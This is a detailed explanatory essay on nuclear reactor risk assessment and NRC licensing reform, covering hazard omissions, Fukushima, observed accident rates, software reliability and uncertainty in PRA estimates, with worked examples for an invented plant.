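Part 53 was already well under way when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, the order behind the NRC's "wholesale revision", on May 23, 2025. The order's influence is clearer in the NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would redefine design basis events. It would change the older licensing rules and adjust Part 53 to match.

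The order calls for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments focus on credible risks. A draft guide that accompanies the proposal, DG-1454, would use such thresholds to sort events into bins. The agency would then set the kind of boundaries that Part 53 leaves to applicants. But data can support only part of the frequency scale. As with core damage, if an event has never happened in the US operating record since 1998, that record can show only that the event is rarer than about once in 900 reactor-years. Below that frequency, estimates have to come largely from a model, even though the threshold itself may be precise.

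For existing plants, three of the proposed changes would give risk estimates more weight:

- New §§ 50.220 and 52.220 would let owners and applicants use risk-informed or performance-based criteria as alternatives to prescriptive requirements.
- Designers could depart from the General Design Criteria without an exemption.
- Under § 50.59, which lets owners make some changes without NRC approval, they could use numerical risk results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency or equipment failures.

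The first two would weaken a safeguard in Regulatory Guide 1.174, the principle that a change must comply with current regulations or come with an exemption request. If the regulations accept alternatives, fewer proposals will fail that test, and decisions will depend more on the other four principles.

The change to § 50.59 matters because the owner does the evaluation, and inspectors may look at a sample of these evaluations later. If the PRA had left out a common-cause failure, the mistake could reach the plant before anyone at the agency saw it. The proposal would also let owners change some calculation methods without prior review, provided they have an acceptable program for verifying and validating the models and quantifying their uncertainty.

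The proposal's major provisions include a voluntary set of quality-assurance criteria called Appendix T. Applicants who met certain conditions could match quality requirements to how much each component matters to safety and risk, and the NRC would end its oversight of some suppliers. This would bring part of the relief that the South Texas operator sought in 1996 into the quality-assurance rules themselves. The idea is related to § 50.69, the rule on risk-informed classification, but the major provisions include no change to that rule.

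The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the industry and the agency $1.86 billion, or about $800 million with future savings discounted at 7 percent a year. Its summary of costs and benefits does not quantify any change in accident risk.

### Who checks the models?

When the rules specify less, more depends on the people who review each application. The NRC's staff do most of the reviewing. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, must by law also review applications to build or operate a power reactor. The Atomic Energy Act requires the agency to hold a hearing before it issues a construction permit, even if nobody contests the application.

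The executive order affects both checks. It directs the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". It also orders the agency to streamline hearings. NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rulemaking notice from April, addresses that instruction for uncontested hearings.

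A narrower committee role need not weaken the review of the first Part 53 plants, since their metrics should count as novel. Later plants are more of a concern, because a second applicant could reuse an approved metric with a new model that might contain a mistake. The Lewis group's 1978 review showed how much outsiders can find wrong in a study whose method they accept.

The order also calls for staff reductions, although it allows some functions, such as licensing new reactors, to grow. Protecting the licensing staff would help with the initial review. But the NRC justifies dropping the single-failure criterion partly by saying that monitoring will show whether equipment performs as assumed, and the agency is cutting back safety inspections at operating plants.

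Under the July proposal, companies could begin building once the NRC had accepted an application for review, subject to safety, security and environmental conditions. The proposal would also set thresholds for when the NRC can require design changes at plants that use a certified design or a factory-built reactor. If reviewers later found that the risk model had left out an accident, they might have to ask for changes to a plant already under construction.

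## What do the risk models leave out?

Every form of regulatory credit depends on a list of accidents that nobody can prove is complete. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 separates three sources of doubt about a PRA. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the input numbers, such as a diesel's failure rate. Model uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model, such as how analysts represent shared failures. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about what the analysts left out. The guide calls its size "difficult (if not impossible)" to determine, because nobody has analyzed the missing part.

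Error bars on a risk estimate reflect only what analysts put into the model. Suppose the invented plant's estimated core damage frequency (CDF) is 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, with a range from 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the plant stood on a coast, and a wave that nobody had modeled could flood every power supply and damage the core once in 1,000 years, the true CDF would be about 10⁻³ a year, about 26 times the estimate.

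### Hazards and operating states

NUREG-1855, the NRC's guidance on uncertainty, separates omissions that analysts know about from those they do not. Analysts may knowingly leave something out because the plant has no earthquake PRA, because they expect the contribution to be negligible, or because nobody agrees on a method. Methods do exist for shutdown periods and some external hazards, but they are less refined than those for accidents that start inside a running plant.

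NRC's *RG 1.200, Rev. 3* (2020) lists more than 40 hazards for analysts to consider, including tsunamis, dam failures, solar storms, falling satellites and mussels that clog a cooling-water intake. Under it, analysts typically model six groups in detail: ordinary internal failures, internal floods, internal fires, earthquakes, high winds and external floods. They can often dismiss the others with simpler calculations.

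Risk models for existing plants have typically left out an external hazard if it adds less than 10⁻⁶ a year to CDF. That is small next to a total of 4 × 10⁻⁵, but 40 hazards just below the cutoff would add about as much as the total. Most omitted hazards are probably far below the cutoff. The cutoff suits newer designs less well, because some have an estimated CDF for internal events below 10⁻⁶ a year. The NRC staff note that analysts may need to use lower screening values for these designs.

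The main answer to a known omission is a bounding analysis, in which the analyst makes assumptions bad enough to cover whatever a full model would show. Suppose the invented plant's PRA leaves out the failure of a dam upstream, and the owner wants to test the diesels less often, which raises the chance that both fail from 0.0014 to 0.0024. The owner could assume that the dam fails once in 10,000 years, that the flood always cuts off the grid, and that it always disables the steam-driven pump:

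Largest addition to the risk increase = 10⁻⁴ × (0.0024 − 0.0014) = 10⁻⁷ per year

The increase was already 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, so the dam barely affects this request and the owner does not need to model it in detail.

The same approach works less well for the plant's total risk. If the flood also disabled the diesels, every dam failure would damage the core, whatever the testing schedule. CDF would rise by 10⁻⁴, which equals the NRC's entire benchmark. The owner would then need a better estimate of how often the dam fails and how high the water would rise.

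The NRC staff also accept stricter limits as compensation for a partial model. If the limit on modeled CDF were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, a plant could have up to 9 × 10⁻⁵ of unmodeled risk and still meet the original benchmark. That would cover many omissions, but not the wave in the example above. Choosing how much stricter the limit should be requires some idea of how large the omission is.

Hazards can also occur together. An earthquake can break a dam or start a tsunami, and a hurricane brings wind, rain and a storm surge. Dang and colleagues report that several countries have included such combinations in their PRAs without needing new modeling methods, though the number of accident sequences sometimes became hard to manage. Simply adding the risk from linked hazards to the risk from the same hazards alone would count some earthquakes twice, and specialists still have no agreed way to combine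 the two.

### Several reactors at once

Most PRAs model one reactor at a time, but many plants have two or more that share a grid connection, a coastline and emergency workers. The NRC's Level 3 project covers a whole site, so its analysts had to go beyond standard practice to model accidents at several reactors and in the pools that hold used fuel.

A single-reactor model can credit the same equipment twice. For example, the portable generator from the diesel request fails 30 percent of the time. Without the generator, and with less diesel testing, the blackout sequence had a frequency of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Suppose the plant has two identical reactors and the generator can supply only one.

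| Share of these blackouts that hit both reactors | Chance that a reactor gets no power from the generator | Blackout sequence per reactor, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 percent | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Half | 47.5 percent | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All | 65 percent | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the last row, the sequence's frequency is higher than the plant's original 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, so the package no longer reduces risk. An analyst who modeled each reactor separately would report the first row for both.

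Regulators also differ on whether to add up the risk from all the reactors at a site. Gordon and colleagues report that the United Kingdom sets site-wide targets for the public's risk of death, whereas South Korea calculates that risk for each reactor. Under a per-reactor limit, a company could build eight reactors where it had planned two without exceeding the limit, although people nearby would face about four times the risk.

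### How well people run the plant

NRC staff acknowledge that nobody can yet explicitly assess how an organization's performance affects risk. NUREG-1855 groups this problem with the effects of aging, among mechanisms missing from the models because nobody has recognized them or because experts do not agree on how to represent them.

A badly run plant can worsen many inputs together. Suppose that, at the invented plant, careless maintenance and poor training doubled the diesels' failure probability to 0.04, the share of failures with a common cause to 10 percent, and the chance that the steam-driven pump fails to 0.2:

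P(both diesels fail) ≈ 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.0056

Sequence frequency ≈ 0.03 × 0.0056 × 0.2 = 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year

Three doublings raise the sequence's frequency to eight times its original value of 4.2 × 10⁻⁶. An analyst who tested each assumption separately would never see an increase of more than about 2.6 times.

The equipment records used in PRA come from real plants, so they already include the effects of ordinary management, good and bad, at the average plant. They don't capture the risk at a plant that is getting worse, because its record lags behind its condition. The NRC relies on inspection and monitoring to catch this decline, but at Davis-Besse both missed the acid damage until a cavity had formed.

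### Why sabotage is handled separately

The NRC's guidance on acceptable PRAs excludes sabotage and other malicious acts from the human failures that analysts model. France's CDF limit for new plants also excludes such acts, according to Gordon and colleagues.

One reason PRAs leave out deliberate attacks is that a PRA multiplies probabilities, and an attacker can make the failures happen together. The 0.0014 chance that both diesels fail applies only to accidents. Someone who wanted to damage the core would disable the diesels and the steam-driven pump at the same time, and could use the smallest combinations of failures in a fault tree as a list of targets. Unlike a flood, an attacker can also adapt when a plant adds a defense.

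The other reason is that nobody knows how often to expect an attack. The National Academies' *Security Risk Assessment* (2016), a chapter in a study of lessons from Fukushima, cites a public database of about 140,000 terrorist incidents in which only 26 entries refer to commercial nuclear facilities. It also describes an industry method that starts by assuming fewer than one large attack a year across the 103 reactors in the United States. Those two figures alone limit the frequency to less than about one attack per 100 reactor-years, which is too high a limit to be of much use beside a CDF benchmark of one in 10,000 reactor-years.

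The NRC therefore uses a deterministic rule. It defines a design basis threat, which sets the number, training, weapons and tactics of the attackers a plant must be able to defend against. Inspectors test the guards in mock attacks. GAO reports that the agency revised the threat in April 2003, after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Keeping sabotage out of the PRA has also kept it out of some public hearings. In December 2002 the commissioners rejected challenges in four licensing cases, partly on the grounds that terrorism did not fit the risk model, according to Nuclear Monitor's *U.S. NRC excludes terrorist issue from licensing hearings* (2003). Antinuclear campaigners who had brought some of the challenges wrote the article. A federal appeals court in California ruled in 2006 that the NRC could not leave terrorism out of environmental reviews just because its risk was hard to quantify.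 Another appeals court sided with the NRC in 2009.

The National Academies committee thought the NRC should try harder to assess these risks. It compared security analysis with reactor safety analysis in the early 1970s, when skeptics also said nobody could estimate such rare events. Analysts could use event trees to explore attacks and ask intelligence experts to rank them. The committee conceded that the list of attacks would probably be incomplete and the estimates subjective. But an earlier round of assessments at every US plant had found that meeting the design basis threat did not necessarily make the risk negligible.

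The comparison with the 1970s is weak in one respect, because failure records for pumps and diesels grew every year and the machines, unlike attackers, did not respond to being studied. Ranking attacks is still useful, because a plant can fix its worst weakness without knowing how often anyone will try to exploit it. But a ranking cannot support the kind of credit that Regulatory Guide 1.174 gives, where the size of the risk estimate matters. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory report for the Department of Energy discusses the benefits of a full security PRA and the technical challenges of developing one.

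### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off northeastern Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant's connection to the grid. The three of its six reactors that were running shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 to 15 meters high reached the plant, where the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood about 10 meters above the sea. Water flooded diesel generators, switchboards and some of the batteries, and the cores of all three reactors that had been running melted over the next few days. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes it as the worst accident at a nuclear power plant since Chernobyl in 1986.

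The hazard was known. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had revised its estimates several times:

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Tsunami height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Original license, based on a 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation using a government earthquake forecast | up to 15.7 m |
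| 2009 | Update using the engineering society's method | 6.1 m |

The 2008 calculation was close to what happened. It assumed that a large earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off the coast, as a government panel had warned in 2002. TEPCO doubted the assumption and asked the engineering society to study it. In a passage quoted by International Business Times, the IAEA found that TEPCO took no interim protective measures in response to the higher estimates and that the regulator did not require it to act promptly.

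TEPCO's engineers had also made a probabilistic estimate. Reuters reported in 2011 that their 2007 paper put the chance of a tsunami testing or exceeding the plant's defenses within 50 years at roughly 10 percent, on the most pessimistic assumptions. That is about one in 500 a year, 20 times the usual benchmark for core damage. A wave just above the defenses would not necessarily have melted a core, but the estimate was a strong reason to look further.

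Earlier planning for accidents at several reactors at once was also weak. Japan's 1990 design guide told designers they need not consider a long loss of all alternating-current power, because workers could be expected to restore the grid or the diesel generators. TEPCO's accident plans let a reactor in trouble draw electricity from its neighbor, but the tsunami disabled the neighbor's supply too. Only one of the site's 13 diesel generators kept supplying power, an air-cooled one on higher ground that workers used to save Units 5 and 6.

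The accidents at the reactors then made one another worse. A hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged the cables and hoses that workers were laying for neighboring units. Hydrogen from Unit 3 flowed through shared ducts into Unit 4, which had no fuel in its reactor, and blew up that building. An analyst who modeled each reactor alone would have missed both events.

Reviewers of the Fukushima disaster blamed the organizations involved more than the risk assessment method. A commission of Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and could have been foreseen and prevented. According to NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable Says IAEA Fukushima Report*, the IAEA found that operators assumed their plants were too safe for such an accident, and that neither the regulator nor the government challenged this assumption.

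Supporters of PRA can therefore argue that Fukushima was a failure to use risk assessment. The plant's operator had evidence of a serious tsunami risk, and a complete PRA would have multiplied the tsunami's estimated frequency by the near certainty of losing all power once water entered the buildings. The argument is largely right, since the tsunami was a known omission, but it does not restore confidence in a published core damage frequency (CDF). Anyone who read the plant's PRA in 2010 would have seen a low figure for internal accidents, and the people who decided what the PRA covered thought a large accident was impossible.

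Fukushima also exposed a limit of defense in depth, the regulators' main protection against accidents that nobody modeled. One tsunami got through most of the plant's layers. According to SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, a summary by a British pro-nuclear group, the IAEA recommended making the layers independent enough that a single hazard cannot challenge them all at once. Someone therefore has to ask what could defeat the layers together, as well as count them, and that requires imagining the hazard.

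Regulators can avoid part of this problem by assuming the failure will happen, whatever its cause. In March 2012 the NRC ordered every US plant to prepare for a long loss of alternating-current power at all its reactors at once, with portable equipment on site and more available from elsewhere. An owner cannot avoid complying by showing that the event is improbable. The equipment itself may not be fully protected, however. In 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to drop a requirement that owners protect it against the floods and earthquakes identified in new studies done after Fukushima, and relied on plant-by-plant reviews instead.

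Dang and colleagues report that many countries have largely finished extending their PRAs to cover external hazards, combinations of hazards and whole sites.

### Predicted and observed accidents

Worldwide, commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents caused large core melts: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Because three reactors melted at Fukushima, the count is five reactors:

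Accidents: 3 ÷ 20,000 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one in about 6,700

Reactors: 5 ÷ 20,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one in 4,000

The second figure is more comparable to CDF, which is a rate per reactor. Including partial melts, such as those at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would raise the rate to about 4 × 10⁻⁴.

Estimates for existing plants are often a few times 10⁻⁵, so the observed rate is several times higher. With only three accidents, chance could explain part of the gap. Counting accidents is better than counting reactors when testing for chance, because the three reactors at Fukushima did not fail independently.

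| Average CDF assumed for all reactors | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 32 percent |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.8 | 5 percent |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 | 0.1 percent |

The record is compatible with an average at the NRC's benchmark but hard to reconcile with 10⁻⁵, which several countries have set as an objective for existing plants.

Several studies make similar comparisons. In 2012 Jos Lelieveld and two colleagues counted four reactors in accidents of the highest international severity rating, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, over about 14,500 reactor-years. They concluded that earlier work had underestimated how often such accidents happen. In a 2016 article in Science & Global Security, the physicist Suvrat Raju used Bayesian methods and found that the accident record ruled out the industry's estimates with very high confidence.

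Critics object that such studies combine different reactor designs and periods. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that could gain power as its cooling water boiled, and it had no Western-style containment building. Three Mile Island happened before the reforms it prompted. Excluding Chernobyl and all reactors of its type leaves two accidents in about 19,400 reactor-years. With an average CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁵, the chance of two or more accidents is 18 percent, so two would not be surprising. If the count starts in 1990, it includes one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one is 45 percent.

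Raju replied that his result held under any reasonable assumption about how safety varied over time and between regions. Choosing the exclusions after the accidents is also a problem. Few people would have excluded Soviet reactors before 1986, and almost nobody would have excluded Japanese ones before 2011. If analysts drop each type of plant once one fails, the remaining record will always look good.

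In 2014 Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque argued that accidents are not independent events occurring at a fixed rate, since safety improves gradually, and used a model that gives recent experience more weight. In their model, Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a core melt in the following year tenfold. An estimate that changes so much after one accident is a weak basis for a regulatory limit. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette (2017) studied a larger set of accidents and incidents, not only core melts, and ranked them by cost among other measures. They found that the rate of costly events per reactor had fallen since the 1970s, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl, but that a few extreme accidents accounted for most of the total cost. They estimated a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, before counting improvements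 made in response to Fukushima.

Because the pooled rate is an average, it can hide large differences between plants. Suppose that 95 percent of reactor-years had a CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and the other 5 percent had a CDF of about 2.2 × 10⁻³. The average would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, the observed accident rate. Most of the PRAs would then be right, and so would the statistical studies. A regulator would still need to know which plants were in the 5 percent, and a PRA that omits the hazard responsible for their higher CDF will not identify them.

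### Software

Digital control systems are another kind of gap in the risk models. Many plants are replacing analog controls with digital ones, which can shut down the reactor or start emergency cooling. Their software can fail, but there is no agreed way to estimate how often.

Software does not wear out, so the usual failure rates do not apply. It fails when certain conditions trigger a mistake that was in the code or the requirements from the start. Redundancy offers little protection, because four identical channels that receive the same signals will fail in the same way. The common-cause share is therefore close to 100 percent, compared with 5 percent for the diesels.

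Testing can establish only modest reliability. Gordon and colleagues report that Canada, India and Romania require that safety systems fail less than once in 1,000 demands, and that Canada requires that reactor shutdown fail less than once in 100,000. To show this with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure for the first limit and 300,000 for the second. They would have to repeat the tests after any significant change to the program, and the tests would have to include unusual conditions that nobody had thought of.

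The NRC has therefore not accepted numerical reliability goals as the only proof that a digital safety system is good enough. Under a 1993 policy, an applicant assumes that the software fails in every channel during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and can use realistic assumptions to calculate whether the plant stays within acceptable limits. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs another way to perform it that the same fault is unlikely to affect, such as a hardwired system or an operator action. The policy also called for independent displays and manual controls in the control room.

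This is a bounding analysis with the failure probability set to 1. It can require an applicant to build a second system to guard against an extremely rare combination of events. In May 2023 the commissioners broadened the policy to let applicants use a risk-informed approach to these failures and justify protective measures other than a diverse backup.

Two invented cases show where this can work. In the first, a digital system opens a valve that is needed only after a certain pipe break, which happens once in 100,000 years. If the system does not respond, the operators fail to open the valve by hand 10 percent of the time.

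Software always fails: 10⁻⁵ × 1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ per year

Even if the software never worked, it would add no more than about 10⁻⁶ a year to core damage frequency, which is at the edge of a "very small" increase under Regulatory Guide 1.174, so the applicant does not need a failure rate for the software.

In the second case, the digital system shuts down the reactor, and the plant calls on it about once a year. A separate backup fails one time in 100. To keep the added risk below 10⁻⁶, the applicant must show that the software fails less than once in 10,000 demands:

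1 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per year

That would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. The risk-informed option therefore offers the most relief for the least important software. For a system the plant needs often, the applicant still has to rely on the diverse backup, or on a failure rate with no agreed method of calculation.

Researchers are trying to narrow this gap. Dang and colleagues describe a benchmark exercise in which five organizations modeled the same digital protection systems at a simplified boiling-water reactor that had lost its main feedwater supply. The exercise began in late 2021 as a more realistic sequel to an earlier one, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency expects to endorse the results by the end of 2026. Agreement among the five would give regulators a common method for representing software in a PRA, but it would not show that their failure probabilities were correct,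 because few failures have been recorded to compare them with.

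## How large are the uncertainties, and does the margin cover them?

A PRA can also be wrong about the accidents it includes. Two analysts could agree on every branch of the invented plant's event tree and still disagree about whether a diesel fails 2 or 3 percent of the time, or how likely the crew is to start the steam-driven pump. The limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174 have to leave room for these errors as well as for missing hazards.

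The engineering societies' standard for PRAs requires analysts to address uncertainty but does not specify how. NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009), better known as NUREG-1855, explains how to do so. The current version dates from 2017.

### Uncertain inputs

The PRA already represents the element of chance in whether a diesel generator starts. More data can reduce parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the probability that it starts.

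Analysts express this uncertainty as a distribution for each input. They usually start from industry records and adjust the distribution as the plant's own failures and successes accumulate. If there are almost no records, they ask experts. A computer then draws one value at random from each input's distribution, calculates the core damage frequency (CDF), and repeats this thousands of times. The owner compares the mean of the results with the NRC's limits.

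Analysts often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Its error factor is the 95th percentile divided by the median. Suppose a proposed change would raise CDF by a median estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year, with an error factor of 10. The high values pull the mean well above the median:

σ = ln(10) ÷ 1.645 = 1.40

Mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = 3 × 10⁻⁷ × 2.66 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷ per year

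That is below 10⁻⁶, so the NRC would consider the request regardless of the plant's total CDF. The table shows how the result depends on the error factor.

| Error factor | Mean increase per year | 95th percentile | Chance that the true increase exceeds 10⁻⁶ | Below the 10⁻⁶ limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 percent | Yes |
| 10 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 20 percent | Yes |
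| 30 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 28 percent | No |

The median is the same in every row, so the owner in the last row has to show that the plant's total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ only because the analysts know less. Comparing means therefore rewards better data. It also rewards understating the spread. Lewis and colleagues found in 1978 that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its error bounds.

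The NRC staff use means because the limits derive from safety goals that the commission meant analysts to compare with mean values. In a 1997 paper cited in NRC guidance, the staff noted that the mean in a typical PRA falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles. For a lognormal distribution, that implies an error factor between about 6 and 16. If a request's mean risk estimate just meets a limit, the true risk would have a 20 to 30 percent chance of exceeding it, even if the model were perfect.

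### When two parts share one estimate

Using the mean of each input is not enough to get the right mean for the plant. Suppose analysts think that a new type of valve is either good, failing once in 1,000 demands, or bad, failing 19 times in 1,000, with equal odds. The mean is 0.01. If a system fails only when two of these valves fail, multiplying the means gives 10⁻⁴. But the valves are the same type, so either both are good or both are bad:

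0.5 × 0.001² + 0.5 × 0.019² = 1.8 × 10⁻⁴

George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described this effect in 1981, and PRA analysts call it the state-of-knowledge correlation. It differs from common-cause failure, in which one event disables both valves. With the state-of-knowledge correlation, the valves fail independently, but any error in the analysts' estimate applies to both. A PRA has to include both effects.

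If two identical parts share a failure probability whose uncertainty is lognormal, the mean probability that both fail is e^(σ²) times the product of their individual means. That ratio is about 1.6 for an error factor of 3, 7 for an error factor of 10, and 72 for an error factor of 30. For three identical parts with an error factor of 10, the mean probability that all three fail is more than 350 times the product of their means.

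In a worked example with Apostolakis and Kaplan's data for two motor-operated valves, the NRC staff found that ignoring the correlation understated the mean by a factor of 2.7 and the variance, a measure of spread, by a factor of about 50. The error can also remove accidents from the model, because PRA software discards combinations of failures whose estimated frequency is below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 10⁻⁹ a year, for example, the software drops a pair of valve failures it estimates at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, even though the correct figure is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ if the error factor is 10.

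The correlation has little effect where failure records are good. Twenty diesel failures in 1,000 starts give an error factor of about 1.4, and at that level the correlation raises the estimated chance that two diesels fail independently by less than 5 percent. It matters much more for new reactors, whose parts have few records and whose estimated CDF may be so low that a discarded combination of failures is a large share of the total.

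### Uncertain models

Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as how operators behave under stress or how much the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps leak when they lose cooling. Sometimes analysts use their judgment to give each model a weight and then combine the results, as they often do for earthquakes. More often they choose one model and check whether another would change the decision.

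They can skip that check if they use a consensus model, which is one that has a published basis, has been peer reviewed and is widely used. The alpha-factor method for common-cause failure is an example. For a licensing decision, the NRC must also have used or accepted the model for that kind of request. As of 2017 there was no agreed list of consensus models. EPRI had compiled a list of candidates, but the NRC had not reviewed it.

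Wide use is weaker evidence than a test against data, and an error in a consensus model can affect every analysis that uses it. As one safeguard under the NRC's guidance, if two consensus models for the same problem give different answers, neither qualifies, and the analyst has to evaluate the difference.

For everything else, owners do sensitivity studies. The simplest assumes that the doubtful item always fails. If the result is still acceptable, no estimate of that item's reliability could change the decision. For example, if the invented plant's steam-driven pump never worked, the plant's current total CDF would rise from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, still below the benchmark of 10⁻⁴.

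But the pump's failure probability matters for the request to test the diesels less often. That request adds 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ a year if the pump fails 10 percent of the time, and 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ if it always fails. The increase reaches 10⁻⁵, the most the NRC normally considers, if the pump fails a third of the time. Since mechanical faults account for 3 percentage points, crew errors would have to account for about 30 instead of 7. The owner has to argue that no reasonable method would give a figure that high.

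The NRC staff do not expect an exhaustive search for alternative assumptions. They define a reasonable alternative as one that specialists broadly accept and whose technical basis is at least as sound as that of the assumption it would replace. This definition keeps the work manageable, but it also excludes minority views that might turn out to be right, as TEPCO's 2008 tsunami calculation did.

To test a doubtful figure, analysts commonly multiply it by 2, 5 or 10, and the NRC staff want them to justify the factor. The staff also want analysts to vary related assumptions together. For example, many diesels need battery power to start, so the time available to repair one depends on how long the batteries last, which in turn depends on how quickly the crew switches off unneeded equipment. Varying these assumptions one at a time can miss most of their combined effect.

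Analysts cannot inspect the equipment or interview the operators of an unbuilt plant. They assume that the plant will be built as designed and operated as intended, and the NRC expects applicants to check those assumptions as information becomes available.

### How far published estimates spread

NUREG-1150, the NRC's study of five plants, reported full distributions. These are its approximate CDF figures for the Surry plant in Virginia, per reactor-year:

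| Cause of accident | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures inside the plant | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Fire | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Earthquakes, using Livermore's hazard estimates | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Earthquakes, using EPRI's hazard estimates | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The error factor is about 6 for failures inside the plant and about 29 for earthquakes when the hazard estimates come from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Livermore and EPRI each asked experts how often strong earthquakes would strike sites in the eastern United States. Switching between their estimates changed the mean by a factor of five, and by a factor of about 25 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

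Under today's benchmark, Regulatory Guide 1.174, the choice between Livermore's and EPRI's figures would determine whether Surry's owner could propose an increase of 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The three means add up to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ a year with Livermore's figures and about 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ with EPRI's, and the owner could propose the increase only in the second case.

Researchers have also tested how much results depend on the analysts. In the 1980s the European Commission's research center at Ispra, Italy, gave several teams the same systems to analyze. In one exercise, 15 teams from 11 countries estimated the probabilities of human errors at one German-designed reactor. Their estimates ranged over orders of magnitude, and teams that used the same method also disagreed widely.

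In a later study with a better benchmark, researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway ran 14 crews through simulated accidents, including a ruptured steam generator tube, and compared the crews' performance with predictions that analysts had made in advance. On some actions the predictions differed by more than a factor of ten. In a follow-up at an American plant's simulator, at least two teams used each method, and teams using the same method still reached different answers.

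These results weaken the case for the diesel request, which depends on the chance that the crew fails to start a pump. The request's margin covers an error of about a factor of four in that figure, but competent teams' estimates differ by more than that for some actions. The owner could reduce the uncertainty by running the plant's crews through the blackout on a simulator. Twenty trials with one or two failures would not confirm a figure of 7 percent, but they would make 30 percent unlikely.

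### Mean or upper percentile?

Some specialists would rather compare the limits with an upper percentile of the risk estimate, so that owners must show with high confidence that the risk is acceptable. Frank von Hippel had a similar standard in mind in 1978 and doubted that risk assessment could ever meet it. The industry's own method for new reactors, NEI 18-04, uses the 95th percentile for doses from design basis events.

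The choice between the mean and the 95th percentile matters less than it seems to. For a lognormal distribution, the 95th percentile is never more than about 3.9 times the mean, however wide the distribution. It is between three and four times the mean in every row of the Surry table. A regulator who wanted the protection of the 95th percentile could get nearly all of it by dividing the limits on the mean by four.

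Means are also more practical because the mean of a total is the sum of the means of its parts, which is not true of percentiles. Adding the 95th percentiles for fire, earthquakes and internal failures would usually overstate the 95th percentile of the total. A regulator of 95 reactors also cares about the expected number of accidents each year, which is the sum of the reactors' mean frequencies.

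The stronger objection to the NRC's practice is that the distribution usually covers only uncertainty in the inputs and leaves out rival models. If an analyst uses EPRI's earthquake estimates and never looks at Livermore's, taking the 95th percentile of the result does not account for the difference between the two. At Peach Bottom the 95th percentile with EPRI's estimates was about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year, while the mean with Livermore's was 7.7 × 10⁻⁵.

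### Adding unlike estimates

The limits apply to the whole plant, so an owner has to add up the risk from internal failures, fires, earthquakes and other hazards. The NRC staff consider adding them mathematically correct because the hazards are independent. But some of the estimates may be more pessimistic than others. For example, analysts doing a fire study may not count equipment that could help after a fire, because counting it would mean tracing every cable in the plant. Simple fire models may also ignore sprinklers.

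The Nuclear Energy Institute argued in 2010 that fire PRAs were predicting more serious fires than plants had experienced. If a fire estimate is four times too high, adding it to a realistic figure for internal failures can push a plant over the benchmark and block a safe change. The NRC staff answers that owners may add the figures but should show each hazard separately and point out known biases. An owner who exceeds a limit because of a pessimistic fire study can do a more detailed one. The owner who wants the change pays for that study, which seems fair, though it favors owners who can afford better models.

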